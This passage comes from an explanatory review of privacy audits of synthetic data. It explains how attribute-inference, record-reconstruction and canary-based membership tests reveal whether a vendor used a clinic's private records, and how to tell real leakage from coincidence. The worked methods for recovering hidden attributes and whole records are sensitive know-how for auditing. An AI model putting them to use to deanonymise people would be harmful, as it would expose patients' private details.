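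Researchers have raised false alarms by using too weak a baseline. Francis re-examined a 2014 warning that a model for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin exposed patients' private attributes. The attack did 22% better than a baseline based on the overall frequency of each value, but only 3% better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it. The US Census Bureau warned that its published 2010 counts exposed people's race and ethnicity, but Francis showed that guessing the majority group of each census block worked better than the bureau's attack. In a later analysis that excluded residents who belonged to their block's majority group, the bureau could still reach 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population.

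Giomi and colleagues built the subtraction into Anonymeter, an open-source tool that attacks a synthetic table and reports the risk. Inference is one of its three tests because European data protection authorities named it in 2014 as one of the risks that anonymised data must resist. Francis notes that the authorities gave no guidance on how much inference is too much. Anonymeter guesses the hidden value by copying it from the nearest synthetic row. To count as a success, a guess at a category must match exactly, and a guess at a number must fall within a tolerance that the user sets.

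The tool also makes random guesses, and if the real attack does no better, it marks the result void instead of reporting no risk. This happened in 12–14% of the inference settings that Giomi and colleagues tried on synthetic data from CTGAN. They checked the measure by mixing real training rows into an unrelated table. The reported risk was about zero with no leaked rows and rose in proportion as they added more. Anonymeter remains in use, for example in the evaluation framework *FEST* (2025). But it attacks randomly chosen people and averages the results, so it could easily miss a leak that affects only a few patients like Mrs Adler.

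### Guesses that depend on the record

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, compared used and unused records across 13 ways of protecting a table. The team had won a 2025 US National Institute of Standards and Technology exercise in attacking such tables. They trained each method on 1,000 rows of the Adult census extract, then hid one field, whether a person's income was high or low, and gave the attacker the rest. Their score gives extra weight to rare values, so always guessing the more common answer scores 50%. The figures below are averages over three attacks.

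| Method | Score on used records | Score on unused records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (deletes rows with rare combinations, keeps the rest) | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges some values between real rows) | 81.4% | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (statistical generator) | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| CTGAN (generative adversarial network) | 51.2% | 50.7% | 0.5 |
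| MST (differentially private, ε = 1) | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 |

An attacker can guess the income of a person whose record was not used about equally well from the Synthpop table and the TabDDPM table. Only the TabDDPM table lets the attacker guess clearly better for people whose records were used. An auditor who looked only at the used records would see scores of 74% for Synthpop and 86% for TabDDPM and might accuse both vendors, although the Synthpop score comes almost entirely from general patterns in the population.

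Cell suppression and rank swapping produce de-identified copies rather than synthetic data, and these copies leave the clearest traces because they still contain real rows. A vendor that relies on de-identification to justify reusing the clinic's data may therefore be easier to catch than one that uses a good generator. But a generator with a small average gap can still leak, as Synthpop did in Scassola and colleagues' shadow attack on an isolated record.

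### Solving for a hidden column

Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, removed the population's share another way, by making the hidden field random. Their game has four steps:

1. A referee takes 1,000 real records and picks one at random from those whose known fields match nobody else's.
2. The referee replaces that person's secret, a yes-or-no field, with the result of a coin flip.
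3. The referee runs the generator on the altered table.
4. The attacker receives the synthetic table and the known fields of all 1,000 people, and guesses the coin flip.

Nobody can predict a coin from general knowledge, so accuracy reliably above 50% must come from that one record's influence on the synthetic data.

Their attack works because a useful synthetic table gives roughly correct answers to counting questions about the original, and every answer narrows down the hidden values. For example, suppose the smoking status of three patients is hidden. Mrs Adler is a woman over 70 who lives in town, Ms Brand is a woman under 70 who lives in a village, and Mr Cole is a man over 70 who lives in a village. Their hidden values are A, B and C, with 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker.

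The attacker first reads percentages from the synthetic table. Say that 52% of its women smoke, 47% of its over-70s and 96% of its villagers. The attacker knows from the other fields that the original table has two people in each of these groups, and multiplies each percentage by two:

A + B = 1.04 (women)
A + C = 0.94 (over-70s)
B + C = 1.92 (villagers)

Solving the equations gives A = 0.03, B = 1.01 and C = 0.91. These round to 0, 1 and 1, so Mrs Adler does not smoke, and Ms Brand and Mr Cole do. The percentages were all slightly wrong, but the errors were too small to change the answer.

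With 1,000 people there are 1,000 unknowns and thousands of questions. Annamalai and colleagues combine two known fields in each question, as in "what share of women over 70 smoke?". The synthetic percentages are only approximate, so the resulting equations contradict one another. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the values between 0 and 1 that minimise the total error, and the attacker rounds them. The attack doesn't rely on finding a synthetic row that resembles the target, so a vendor can't stop it by deleting copies of real records.

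Annamalai and colleagues played the game 500 times per setting on two datasets. One was a 16-field Californian extract from the American Community Survey, where the secret was a person's sex. The other was a ten-field extract from San Francisco fire department call records, where the secret was whether the unit sent had advanced life support. The attack was most accurate against RAP, a generator that adjusts a synthetic table until its counts match those of the original. Using a million synthetic rows, the attacker guessed the coin flip correctly 87.4% of the time on the survey data and 94.8% on the fire data. The attack also worked against BayNet, with an AUC above 0.75. It did no better than guessing against CTGAN and IndHist, but their tables reproduced the original statistics badly.

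The targets were random records with a unique combination of known fields, whereas Stadler and colleagues had found hand-picked outliers exposed, so this leak is not confined to people like Mrs Adler. But the setup favoured the attacker. Annamalai and colleagues had set RAP to match the same kind of three-field counts that the attack uses, and they generated a thousand synthetic rows for every real one. With only 1,000 synthetic rows, accuracy against RAP fell to 72% on the survey data and 73% on the fire data, and with 100 rows it was about 55% on both. A larger sample from the same generator gives more precise percentages, so a vendor that tests a small sample for privacy and then publishes a large one will underestimate the risk. With a differentially private version of RAP (ε = 10), the attack on the survey data did no better than guessing.

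Golob and colleagues retested the attack on yes-or-no fields, and it did not beat ordinary classifiers. On the Adult extract, for example, it scored 76.1% for sex, against 80.4% for a random forest, a common type of classifier. The two studies are compatible, because Golob and colleagues attacked synthetic versions of Adult with about 10,000 rows, and Annamalai and colleagues had also found that older attacks did better than reconstruction at that size. Reconstruction did better only with 100,000 rows or more.

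An outsider would rarely know every field but one for every person in a table. The clinic's auditor knows every field, including the hidden column, which makes the problem easier. The auditor still lacks the coin flip, because Mrs Adler's real diagnosis isn't random. The clinic could create its own coin flip by randomising a harmless yes-or-no field before sending its files, but this would help only if the vendor kept that field in its table.

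### Generators that blend neighbours

Some generators mix real records that lie close together instead of fitting a model to the whole table. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, 2026) examined three that people use to share health data. SMOTE interpolates between a real record and one of its k nearest neighbours. Avatar, the basis of a commercial product that several hospitals use, takes a randomly weighted average of a record's k nearest neighbours in a compressed version of the data. Simulant builds a record field by field, taking each value from a randomly chosen neighbour and adding a little noise.

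Lautraite and colleagues split each dataset in half and gave one half to the generator. They then trained one predictor on the synthetic data and another on the unused half, and used both to predict each column for the people in the generator's half. The table shows the share of columns where the predictor trained on synthetic data did better, with k = 10.

| Dataset | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
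|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours (449 records) | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| HIV trial (2,139 records) | 100% | 88% | 28% |
| Californian housing (20,640 records) | 89% | 78% | 0% |

This comparison is demanding because synthetic data is normally a degraded copy. Real records from the same population should predict at least as well unless the synthetic data contains information specific to the people being attacked, so the results for SMOTE and Avatar are strong evidence of leakage. However, the test counts only how many columns are won, not by how much. The breast tumour data has only ten columns. If each were an independent coin flip, seven or more wins would happen 17% of the time, so Simulant's 70% is weak evidence.

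Simulant's 0% on housing does not show that it is safe. Models trained on its housing data had about three times the prediction error of models trained on real data, so it may have leaked little because its output kept little of the information in the real data. On the two medical datasets, a membership attack still detected about 20% of the records Simulant had used, at a 10% false positive rate.

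With k = 2, an attacker who knew none of the fields could reconstruct whole records from Avatar's synthetic data. Each synthetic record lies between two real ones, so lines drawn through pairs of nearby synthetic records tend to cross at real records. Lautraite and colleagues recovered 122 of the 449 breast tumour records this way, and 80% of their reconstructions were correct. On the other two datasets, no more than 6% were. The breast tumour result matters because two research groups have used k = 2 to release data about multiple sclerosis patients. The same breast tumour data scored well on Avatar's own safety metric, since for 98% of patients the nearest synthetic record was not the one made from their own.

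### Harm and proof of use

Attribute inference shows harm more directly than membership inference. If a neighbour can work out Mrs Adler's diagnosis, she is harmed whether or not the vendor used her letter. But the clinic wants to know whether the vendor broke its promise, and a correct guess is evidence of that only if it would have been less likely had the vendor not used her letter.

In the smoker example, a correct guess is 0.76 / 0.70, or about 1.09, times as likely for a patient whose record the vendor used as for one whose record it didn't. If the auditor initially put the chance that the vendor had used a particular smoker's record at 50%, a correct guess raises it to only 52%. A correct guess about Mrs Adler could be much stronger evidence, since almost no attack would guess an adrenal tumour for a woman of her age and postcode without some trace of her record. But the auditor has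 to choose her and the field in advance, because among 10,000 patients and dozens of columns, a few unlikely guesses will be correct by chance.

Measures designed for deciding whether to publish a table can mislead an auditor. Francis proposes a score that combines precision, the share of guesses that are right, with recall, the share of people the attacker makes a guess about. He treats any table that scores below 0.5 as safe to release. A table can therefore pass even if an attacker can guess about one person in 1,000 and be right 92% of the time, against a baseline of 10%. That is reasonable for a publisher, because few attackers would bother with an attack that works on so few people. But among the clinic's 10,000 patients, the same attack would make ten guesses and get about nine right, where outside knowledge predicted one. That would be strong evidence that the vendor had used the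 clinic's files.

Golob and colleagues also used attribute inference to test membership, scoring each record by how well the attack recovered its hidden fields. This test was weaker than one based on distance. On the most exposed version of the Adult table, its AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.97 for a nearest-neighbour measure.

Even so, the attribute test caught people whom the distance test missed. When Golob and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 records used to train a diffusion model, the tests ranked 3,269 of them on opposite sides of the median. People whom only the distance test flagged tended to be ordinary people with rare hidden values, whose rows the generator had nearly copied. Those whom only the attribute test flagged were more often unusual people, including women and members of racial minorities, whom the generator had modelled without copying.

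## What trace does a private text leave in generated text?

Attacks on synthetic tables compare columns, which prose lacks. Suppose the vendor fine-tuned a language model on the clinic's letters and sampled 100,000 synthetic letters from it. The auditor would first think to search them for copied passages. Such copies appear when the training data repeats a text often enough. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes a test with five invented sets of personal details, each inserted 100 times among clinical notes. A generator trained without differential privacy reproduced three of the five in its synthetic notes.

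Mrs Adler's letter appeared only once in the files, so a search for copies in the generated text would probably find nothing. Two studies used planted canaries to look for fainter traces.

### Counting word pairs

Meeus and colleagues ran the same experiment on their film reviews (a dataset called SST-2) and their news articles (AG News).

1. They prepared 1,000 canaries and added a random half of them to the training text.
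2. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result and sampled synthetic reviews or articles from it.
3. They counted how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic text. These counts make up a very simple language model, which can assign a probability to any text.
4. They scored each canary by the probability that this simple model gives it.
5. They compared that score with the canary's scores under four reference models, each trained with a different set of canaries.

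The synthetic texts look harmless. Slides by Meeus and colleagues show a real excerpt that mocks "two guys who desperately want to be quentin tarantino when they grow up" and a synthetic one that praises "one of the most enjoyable romantic comedies of the year", a phrase generic enough to have come from many sources.

The probability of word b after word a is

(count of "a b" + 1) / (count of "a" + V),

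where V is the number of different words in the vocabulary. The added 1 keeps an unseen pair from having a probability of zero. Suppose V is 50,000 and "retired" occurs 3,000 times in the synthetic letters, six times followed by "beekeeper". The pair's probability is 7 in 53,000. If the generator would never have written the pair without Mrs Adler's letter, the probability would have been 1 in 53,000, so her letter has made this part of its own wording seven times as probable.

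Most of the evidence is less obvious. Suppose a routine pair would occur 400 times without a given letter and occurs 420 times with it. Its probability rises by 5%, but chance alone often moves such a count by 20, so the pair proves nothing by itself. If 20 pairs in the letter all rise by 5%, however, the letter becomes about 2.7 times as probable. Chance pushes some counts up and others down, so 20 rises out of 20 are unlikely to be luck.

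The reference models correct for how ordinary a text is, as the reference sample does in attacks on tabular data. The auditor has to copy the vendor's whole pipeline four times to train them.

For canaries that resembled the rest of the training text, detection from the synthetic text had an AUC of 0.74 on the film reviews and 0.68 on the news articles. With access to the fine-tuned model, the AUCs for the same kind of canaries were 0.91 and 0.99. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

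Meeus and colleagues also tried scoring each canary by its resemblance to the most similar synthetic texts, using either shared words or embeddings, but both versions did worse than counting word pairs. The generator had slightly changed which words it put together across many texts that had little else in common with the canary, and it had seldom rewritten any one canary.

### Why the strangest canaries echo least

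An auditor with access to the generator usually gets the strongest signal from bizarre canaries, such as strings of random words. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights most where the model predicts badly, and it predicts random words very badly. Like outliers in a table, these canaries also teach the model things that no other training text does.

Meeus and colleagues found that such canaries work much less well when the auditor has only synthetic text. A language model generates one word at a time, based on the words before it, so it can generate the memorable part of a canary only if it first happens to generate the part that leads there.

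Suppose the clinic plants two canaries, and the vendor's generator memorises both. One opens with "Thank you for referring this pleasant lady" and then says that her parrot speaks Latin. The other is a string of random words starting with "harbour violet eleven". If one in 50 of the 100,000 synthetic letters opens with the polite phrase, about 2,000 do. If one in 500 of those then mentions the parrot, about four synthetic letters will contain it. But the generator might start only one letter in ten million with "harbour violet". The random canary would then almost certainly not appear in the synthetic letters, although anyone who could type its first three words into the generator might get the rest.

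Meeus and colleagues therefore built canaries with an ordinary opening and a surprising ending. These canaries were easier to detect in synthetic text. They controlled the endings' perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely next words. Mitchell and colleagues, who copied the design, report that endings with a perplexity between 28 and 110 had worked well.

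Real letters can have this structure by accident. Mrs Adler's letter probably opens like hundreds of others, then mentions the choir practice and the tumour. If so, it is more likely to leave a trace than a letter that is unusual from its first line.

The rule depends on how the vendor makes its synthetic data. In private evolution, private records vote for public candidates, and no generator has to produce text like the canary. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited that method by planting probes among the candidates for the canary to vote for. Random strings worked best as canaries, revealing about two thirds of the privacy loss that the method's formal guarantee allows, while natural text revealed at most 40%.

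Canaries also need some content that nobody could guess, such as a latinate parrot. "Follow-up in six weeks" is too predictable. Similarly, a model that completes a diabetic patient's letter with the usual drug may be relying on general medical knowledge. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a position paper on synthetic health records, therefore recommends random canaries, whose content is independent of the clinical course.

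### Training a second model on the synthetic text

Counting word pairs misses more diffuse influence. For example, a letter about a beekeeper might make the generator write slightly more about gardens or hobbies. To detect these effects, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the table of word pairs with a full language model. They fine-tuned it on the synthetic text and tested whether it had become better at predicting the canaries.

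Their private records were the Enron emails, a large set of internal company messages made public during a US federal investigation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on about 466,000 of them. They had 6,000 canaries of each type, and put 3,000 into the training emails and kept 3,000 as controls. They sampled 100,000 synthetic emails and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B, the auxiliary model, on those emails. Each canary's score was

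log(probability under the auxiliary model) − log(probability under the original Gemma).

The subtraction partly replaces the reference models, because it keeps text from scoring high just for being easy for any language model to predict. It also takes much less compute. The one auxiliary model needed only a fine-tuning run, which took 128 chip-hours by the study's own accounting. Each reference pipeline would also have needed a set of 100,000 synthetic emails, which took 800 chip-hours to generate, so four pipelines would have taken about 3,700.

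Most of the canaries came from the original Gemma, prompted to write plausible emails from an American energy company around the year 2000. Mitchell and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often as it increases. At 0.8 the emails are sensible, such as a note about track maintenance delaying a propane shipment. At 2.0 they start well but break down into fragments, and at 3.0 they are nearly noise from the start. For comparison, they also used real Enron emails held out from training, strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), and their copy of the design by Meeus and colleagues.

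They measured leakage with μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. A procedure satisfies this form of differential privacy if deciding whether one record was included is at least as hard as deciding which of two bell curves a single number came from. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 0 and μ. To estimate μ from a test, they computed

μ = max |Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)|

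over all reasonable thresholds. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 1% becomes about −2.3. If μ is 1, the best test at a 1% false positive rate detects 9% of used records. If μ is 2 it detects 37%, and if μ is 3 it detects 75%. With 3,000 canaries in each group, a flawless test gets 7.17.

AUCs can be put on the same scale if the scores form two bell curves of equal width. The AUCs of 0.74 and 0.68 that Meeus and colleagues obtained from synthetic text then correspond to μ values of about 0.9 and 0.7, and the AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99 from the generator correspond to about 1.9 and 3.3.

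The table gives some of the Google results. The word-pair test here is a simplified version without reference models.

| Canary and number of copies | Word pairs: true positives at 1% false positives | Auxiliary model: at 1% | Auxiliary model: at 10% | Auxiliary model: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real held-out emails, 10 copies | 1.4% | 12.3% | 31.5% | 1.45 |
| Ordinary opening, surprising ending, 10 copies | 1.8% | 17.2% | 39.4% | 2.04 |
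| Written at temperature 0.8, 10 copies | 1.2% | 17.2% | 40.2% | 1.87 |
| Written at temperature 2.0, 10 copies | 1.5% | 32.7% | 64.5% | 2.50 |
| Written at temperature 3.0, 10 copies | 1.5% | 24.3% | 52.9% | 2.52 |
| Random tokens, 10 copies | 1.3% | 2.4% | 17.1% | 0.61 |
| Ordinary opening, surprising ending, 3 copies | 1.6% | 2.1% | 16.0% | 0.39 |
| Written at temperature 0.8, 3 copies | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.6% | 0.70 |
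| Written at temperature 2.0, 3 copies | 1.5% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 0.36 |

The auxiliary model found far more than the word-pair test did. Without reference models, the word-pair test was barely better than chance, even on canaries that followed Meeus and colleagues' design. Copying whole pipelines probably gave the earlier study much of its power, although the two studies also differ in their data and canaries.

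The Google study's pseudo-code lists the inserted canaries among the inputs to the auxiliary model's training, but this appears to be a mistake. If the auxiliary model had trained on the canaries themselves, the test would detect them however little the synthetic emails leaked, which would undermine the study. The appendix describes training on the 100,000 synthetic emails only, and the scores fit that description. When Gemma trained directly on ten copies of high-temperature canaries, the test separated them perfectly from the controls. An auxiliary model that had seen the canaries in five passes over its data should have come close to that, but the test detected at most a third of them at a 1% false positive rate.

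The μ values somewhat overstate detection, because each is the largest gap found at any threshold. A μ of 2.50 implies 57% detection at a 1% false positive rate, but the actual figure was 33%. Taking the maximum also gives worthless tests a score above zero. At the strictest threshold allowed, a test that flagged 20 inserted canaries and 10 controls would get a μ of 0.23, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about one time in ten. The word-pair test's μ values, between 0.10 and 0.27, are therefore mostly or entirely noise. An auditor should rely on the true positive rates.

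Mitchell and colleagues also gave the auxiliary model the first 50 tokens of each canary and asked for the next ten. The model completed noticeably more of the inserted canaries than of the controls, and did best on canaries written at temperature 0.8. Someone who has only the synthetic emails can therefore recover wording from some of the private ones if they already know how those emails begin.

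Canaries that the test identified perfectly from the generator were still only partly detectable from the synthetic emails. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a developer protects its training data considerably by keeping the generator private and releasing only synthetic data.

The best canary depends on the generator's capacity. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. When LoRA adds fewer weights, a text must be less strange to be memorised. In tests on the smaller Gemma 3 1B with access to the generator, the best temperature rose from about 1 with the fewest added weights to 2 with the most. Random tokens were hard to memorise unless the researchers trained all of the weights. An auditor who doesn't know how the vendor trained its generator should plant several kinds of canaries.

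### From planted canaries to Mrs Adler's letter

Detection dropped sharply when the canaries appeared three times instead of ten. For canaries written at temperature 2.0, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 32.7% to 2.4%. Mitchell and colleagues do not report testing synthetic emails with canaries that appeared only once, as most private letters do. This method therefore probably can't detect a single letter like Mrs Adler's, at least in a dataset of that size.

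Canaries can be informative as a group even when no single flag is reliable. With three copies at temperature 0.8, the test at a 10% false positive rate flagged about 500 of the 3,000 inserted canaries and 300 of the 3,000 controls. As with the synthetic tables, a gap that large can reveal that the vendor used the files. But the clinic would need many canaries. If the rates carried over, 100 inserted and 100 control letters would give about 17 flags against 10, which could easily be chance. With 500 of each, it would be about 83 against 50, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, 500 canaries in three copies make 1,500 fake letters, or 13% of everything in the vendor's files. Removing duplicates before training, a common step, would also reduce the three copies to one.

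Such heavy use of canaries is normal in this research. Canaries replaced 6.4% of the Enron training emails in the ten-copy runs. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) uses artificial patient records much like the clinic's, and 2,340 of its 7,340 training records are copies of canaries. Vendors have reason to refuse to insert canaries, because strange ones can make the generator worse. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training two models identically, one with canaries for the audit and one without to produce the synthetic data. That doesn't help the clinic, because the vendor would choose what goes into the audited model's training data.

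Canaries repeated the same number of times can leave traces of different strength. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) hid a four-digit code in each canary and ranked the right code among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the fine-tuned model assigned it. Moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth improved the code's typical rank from about 1,040th to about 90th. In another task, where the weight adjustments shrank during training, late canaries left weaker traces than early ones. In a model that reads screenshots, adding canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times made those that appeared only once much easier to detect.

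The largest effect came from whether the code was also in the model's input during training. When it was, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorised it, even after 64 appearances. When the researchers blanked it out of the input, the model typically ranked the right code first after 16 appearances. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the models themselves, not text they generated, but a generator can't pass on what it hasn't memorised. Meeus and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both gave their generators a short generic prompt and trained them to produce the whole text, which forces memorisation. If a vendor fine-tuned a model to turn consultation notes into letters, the trace would probably be much weaker, because the notes would already contain the patient's details.

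Mitchell and colleagues included canaries that appeared only once in their experiments with differential privacy, but there they tested the generator and not the synthetic emails. They trained Gemma 3 1B with so little noise that the formal guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or about 570 under more realistic assumptions. Both figures are too large to rule out a perfect test. The noise still reduced what they could measure. After about half the training that the noisy model needed to match ordinary training in quality, only canaries written by Gemma at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 exceeded a μ of 1.35, which corresponds to detecting 75% of used records at a 25% false positive rate. An auditor using any of the older canary types would have measured a μ no higher than that. After the full training, canaries written by Gemma were again the only ones to exceed 1.35.

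There is less evidence on real records. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) picked the most unusual texts from datasets that included hospital discharge summaries, and used a word-sequence test to look for them in synthetic text. To save computing time, it fitted the four reference models directly to real text instead of rerunning the generator. The overall AUC was low, though some signal appeared at particular thresholds. The generators used differential privacy, so a good test should find little, and the result doesn't show how exposed such texts would be without that protection. Auditors can also test without canaries by comparing used records with a random holdout set, as Amin and colleagues do.

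A record's share of the training data probably matters more than anything else. In the Google study, ten copies of a canary made up about one in 46,600 training emails. If the generator reproduced its training mix exactly, about two of the 100,000 synthetic emails would reflect that canary. Mrs Adler's letter is one of 10,000, so by the same calculation about ten of the vendor's 100,000 synthetic letters would reflect hers. The calculation ignores how well the generator learned the letter, which appeared once in its training data rather than ten times, but it suggests that records in a small private dataset are more exposed than the Enron emails were. If the vendor had pooled the clinic's letters with ten million others, her share would be a hundredth of one synthetic letter, and the kinds of test described here would detect little.

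Large developers may well work at that scale, and they may also filter the generated text. A vendor that discards synthetic letters with odd wording or personal details would discard many of the letters that carry a trace. Neither study included such a filter. Both also sampled from a freshly fine-tuned model, while a large developer's generator may have gone through several further rounds of training. After that much training, membership is hard to detect even with direct access to the model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on open models with public training data, covers every stage from initial training to final tuning, and the best membership test on it had an AUC of 0.68.

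## How can an auditor tell leakage from coincidence?

Suppose the auditor searches the vendor's 100,000 synthetic letters for patients' phone numbers and finds Mrs Adler's. The match could be a coincidence, because chance alone can produce many such matches. Say the clinic's area has a million possible numbers, every synthetic letter contains one of them at random, and the 10,000 patients all have different numbers. Each letter then has a 1% chance of containing some patient's number, so the auditor should expect about 1,000 matches even if the vendor never opened the clinic's files.

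Amin and colleagues give three causes for such matches, which they call phantom disclosures. The generator may have picked up a general pattern from its training records, such as the local area code. It may have tended to produce such text before it was trained on any private record, since every language model can write something in the format of a phone number. Or the public model behind it may already have been trained on the person's details, for instance from the choir's website. The auditor only needs to know how often such matches occur for records that the vendor didn't use, not which cause produced a match.

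### What a false positive rate has to measure

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that most accusations fail to rule out coincidence. The false positive rate for Mrs Adler's letter is the probability that the test would flag it if the vendor had run the same pipeline without it. To measure that directly, the auditor would have to rerun the pipeline many times without her letter, but an outsider lacks the vendor's other data and the budget.

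Auditors therefore run the test on control letters, which they know the vendor didn't use. But a low false alarm rate on those letters may be a poor guide to the rate on the letter they are investigating. Suppose that, by chance in training, half of all models never exposed to that letter would assign it a high probability, while all of them would assign the control letters a low one. An auditor would see no false alarms among the controls and estimate a rate of zero, although the rate for the letter under investigation is 50%.

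The usual ways of choosing controls have problems. Auditors can use texts written after the model was trained, but those mention new events (or, in the clinic's case, new drugs), so a test may detect the difference in dates instead of any memory of the older texts. Auditors can also compare texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. This is fairer, but it covers only a narrow window, and if the developer collected that source long before the cutoff, none of the tested texts went into the training data.

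A third option is to compare a published text with versions the author never published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on the web but not on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because reviews and fan pages use the name so often.

That last objection matters less for private records, since nobody publishes pages about Mrs Adler's letter. But the clinic probably sent a copy to a hospital, which may also be the vendor's customer, on looser terms. A trace of the letter would then show that the vendor used a copy, but not whether it was the clinic's.

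Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests when the data that goes in is chosen at random before the developer collects anything. If the owner draws one item at random from N equally likely alternatives, a model built without using that item has at most a k/N chance of ranking it in its top k. Planted marks rely on this, as do control groups that the owner picks by coin flip.

Machine-written text can be a misleading control, even though a freshly generated letter can't have been in anyone's training data. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) tested such controls on GPT-Neo, an open model with public training data. The simplest membership test flags text that the model predicts well. On Wikipedia passages, it ranked training passages above unused human-written ones with an AUC of 0.66. When Llama 3.1 wrote the unused passages instead, the AUC fell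 to 0.20, which means that the new text usually scored as more likely to be training data than the real training passages did. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the AUC was 0.39. This happens because language models choose probable words, and text made of probable words scores high on the test.

Not every test erred in this direction. One that adjusts for how well a text compresses scored 0.62 with human-written controls and 0.96 with controls written by Llama 2. Naseh and Mireshghallah call that test more robust, but the model and its training passages were the same both times, so the increase came from the change of controls, not from memorisation.

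The clinic could see the same effect if its doctors draft letters with an AI tool. Most language models are likely to assign high probability to those letters, whatever data they trained on, so the control group needs the same share of AI-drafted letters as the suspect group.

### Withholding a random half

Amin and colleagues built their audit around a control group of this kind. It needs the private records and the synthetic data but no access to the generator, and it goes as follows:

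1. Flip a coin for each private record. Heads go to the generator, and tails form the holdout set.
2. Generate the synthetic data from the first half.
3. List the features that occur in only one record of the whole collection, such as a phone number or a particular run of 11 to 20 words.
4. Find the features on that list that also appear in the synthetic data, and count how many belong to used records and how many to held-out ones.

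The null hypothesis, called zero learning, is that the private records had no effect on the output. If it is true, the matches don't depend on the coin flips, and the auditor could just as well have flipped the coins after finding the matches. About half the matches should then fall on each side.

Let ℓ be the number of matches, dᵢ the number that come from record i, p the probability that a record was used, and α the false alarm rate that the auditor will tolerate. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the number of matches from used records reaches the critical value

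c = pℓ + √(½ · Σdᵢ² · ln(1/α)).

The first term is the number of matches expected by chance. The second is a safety margin, which grows when a few records supply many of the matches.

One of their datasets, Postings, consists of job advertisements from LinkedIn. A Gemini model rewrote each advertisement in the used half, with instructions to avoid exact sentences and personal information. The rewrites still contained 121 personal details, each unique to one advertisement, with 116 from the used half and 5 from the holdout set. If the matches were coincidental, the expected number from the used half would be 60.5. If every match comes from a different advertisement, Σdᵢ² is 121, and with α = 5% the margin is √(½ · 121 · 3.0), or about 13.5. The critical value is therefore 74, far below the observed 116.

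Subtracting the margin from the observed count and dividing by 121 gives a lower bound of about 0.85 on the probability that a match falls in the used half. Amin and colleagues report 0.836. The difference suggests that some advertisements supplied more than one match. About thirteen advertisements with two matches each would account for the difference.

The bound also implies a minimum ε for differential privacy. With equal halves, an ε-differentially private generator can put a match in the used half with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A probability of 0.85 therefore requires an ε of at least ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 1.7, with 95% confidence. The reported 0.836 gives a minimum of 1.6. A second version of the test, which counts records instead of features and uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 2.3.

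The margin keeps the test from counting the same evidence many times. In rewritten comments from the New York Times website, 1,358 of 1,368 matching word sequences came from the used half, yet the test did not reject the null hypothesis. Word sequences overlap, so a single copied passage of 30 words contains 155 sequences of 11 to 20 words, and a few long copies could supply nearly all of the matches. The reported bound implies that the 1,368 matches carry about as much evidence as three independent comments, which would all come from the used half by chance one time in eight.

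The formula is more cautious than necessary, which could cause the clinic to miss leakage. A clinic can hardly withhold half of its letters from the vendor that stores them, but it might withhold a random tenth. If there were again 121 matches, all from letters that the vendor had received, the critical value would be 108.9 + 13.5 = 122.4, which is more than the total number of matches. But the probability that all 121 would come from received letters by chance is 0.9¹²¹, or about three in a million. An auditor with an uneven split should use the exact binomial calculation.

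### Rewritten, fine-tuned and differentially private data

Amin and colleagues audited three kinds of generator. In the first, Gemini rewrote each record once. In the second, a small Gemma model fine-tuned on the records produced 100,000 new ones. In the third, the same model produced another 100,000 after training with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training to achieve differential privacy (here with ε = 10). The Finance dataset contains about 56,000 invented financial documents, and the Panorama and Panorama+ datasets contain posts and profiles of invented people.

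| Generator | Dataset and feature | Matches, used half | Matches, holdout set | Leak detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Postings, personal details | 116 | 5 | Yes |
| Rewriting | Panorama, personal details | 37 | 2 | Yes |
| Rewriting | Finance, personal details | 17 | 14 | No |
| Rewriting | Panorama+, word sequences | 23 | 20 | No |
| Fine-tuning | Finance, personal details | 492 | 271 | Yes |
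| Fine-tuning | Panorama+, personal details | 356 | 230 | Yes |
| DP-SGD | Finance, personal details | 15 | 11 | No |
| DP-SGD | Finance, word sequences | 7,269 | 6,424 | No |

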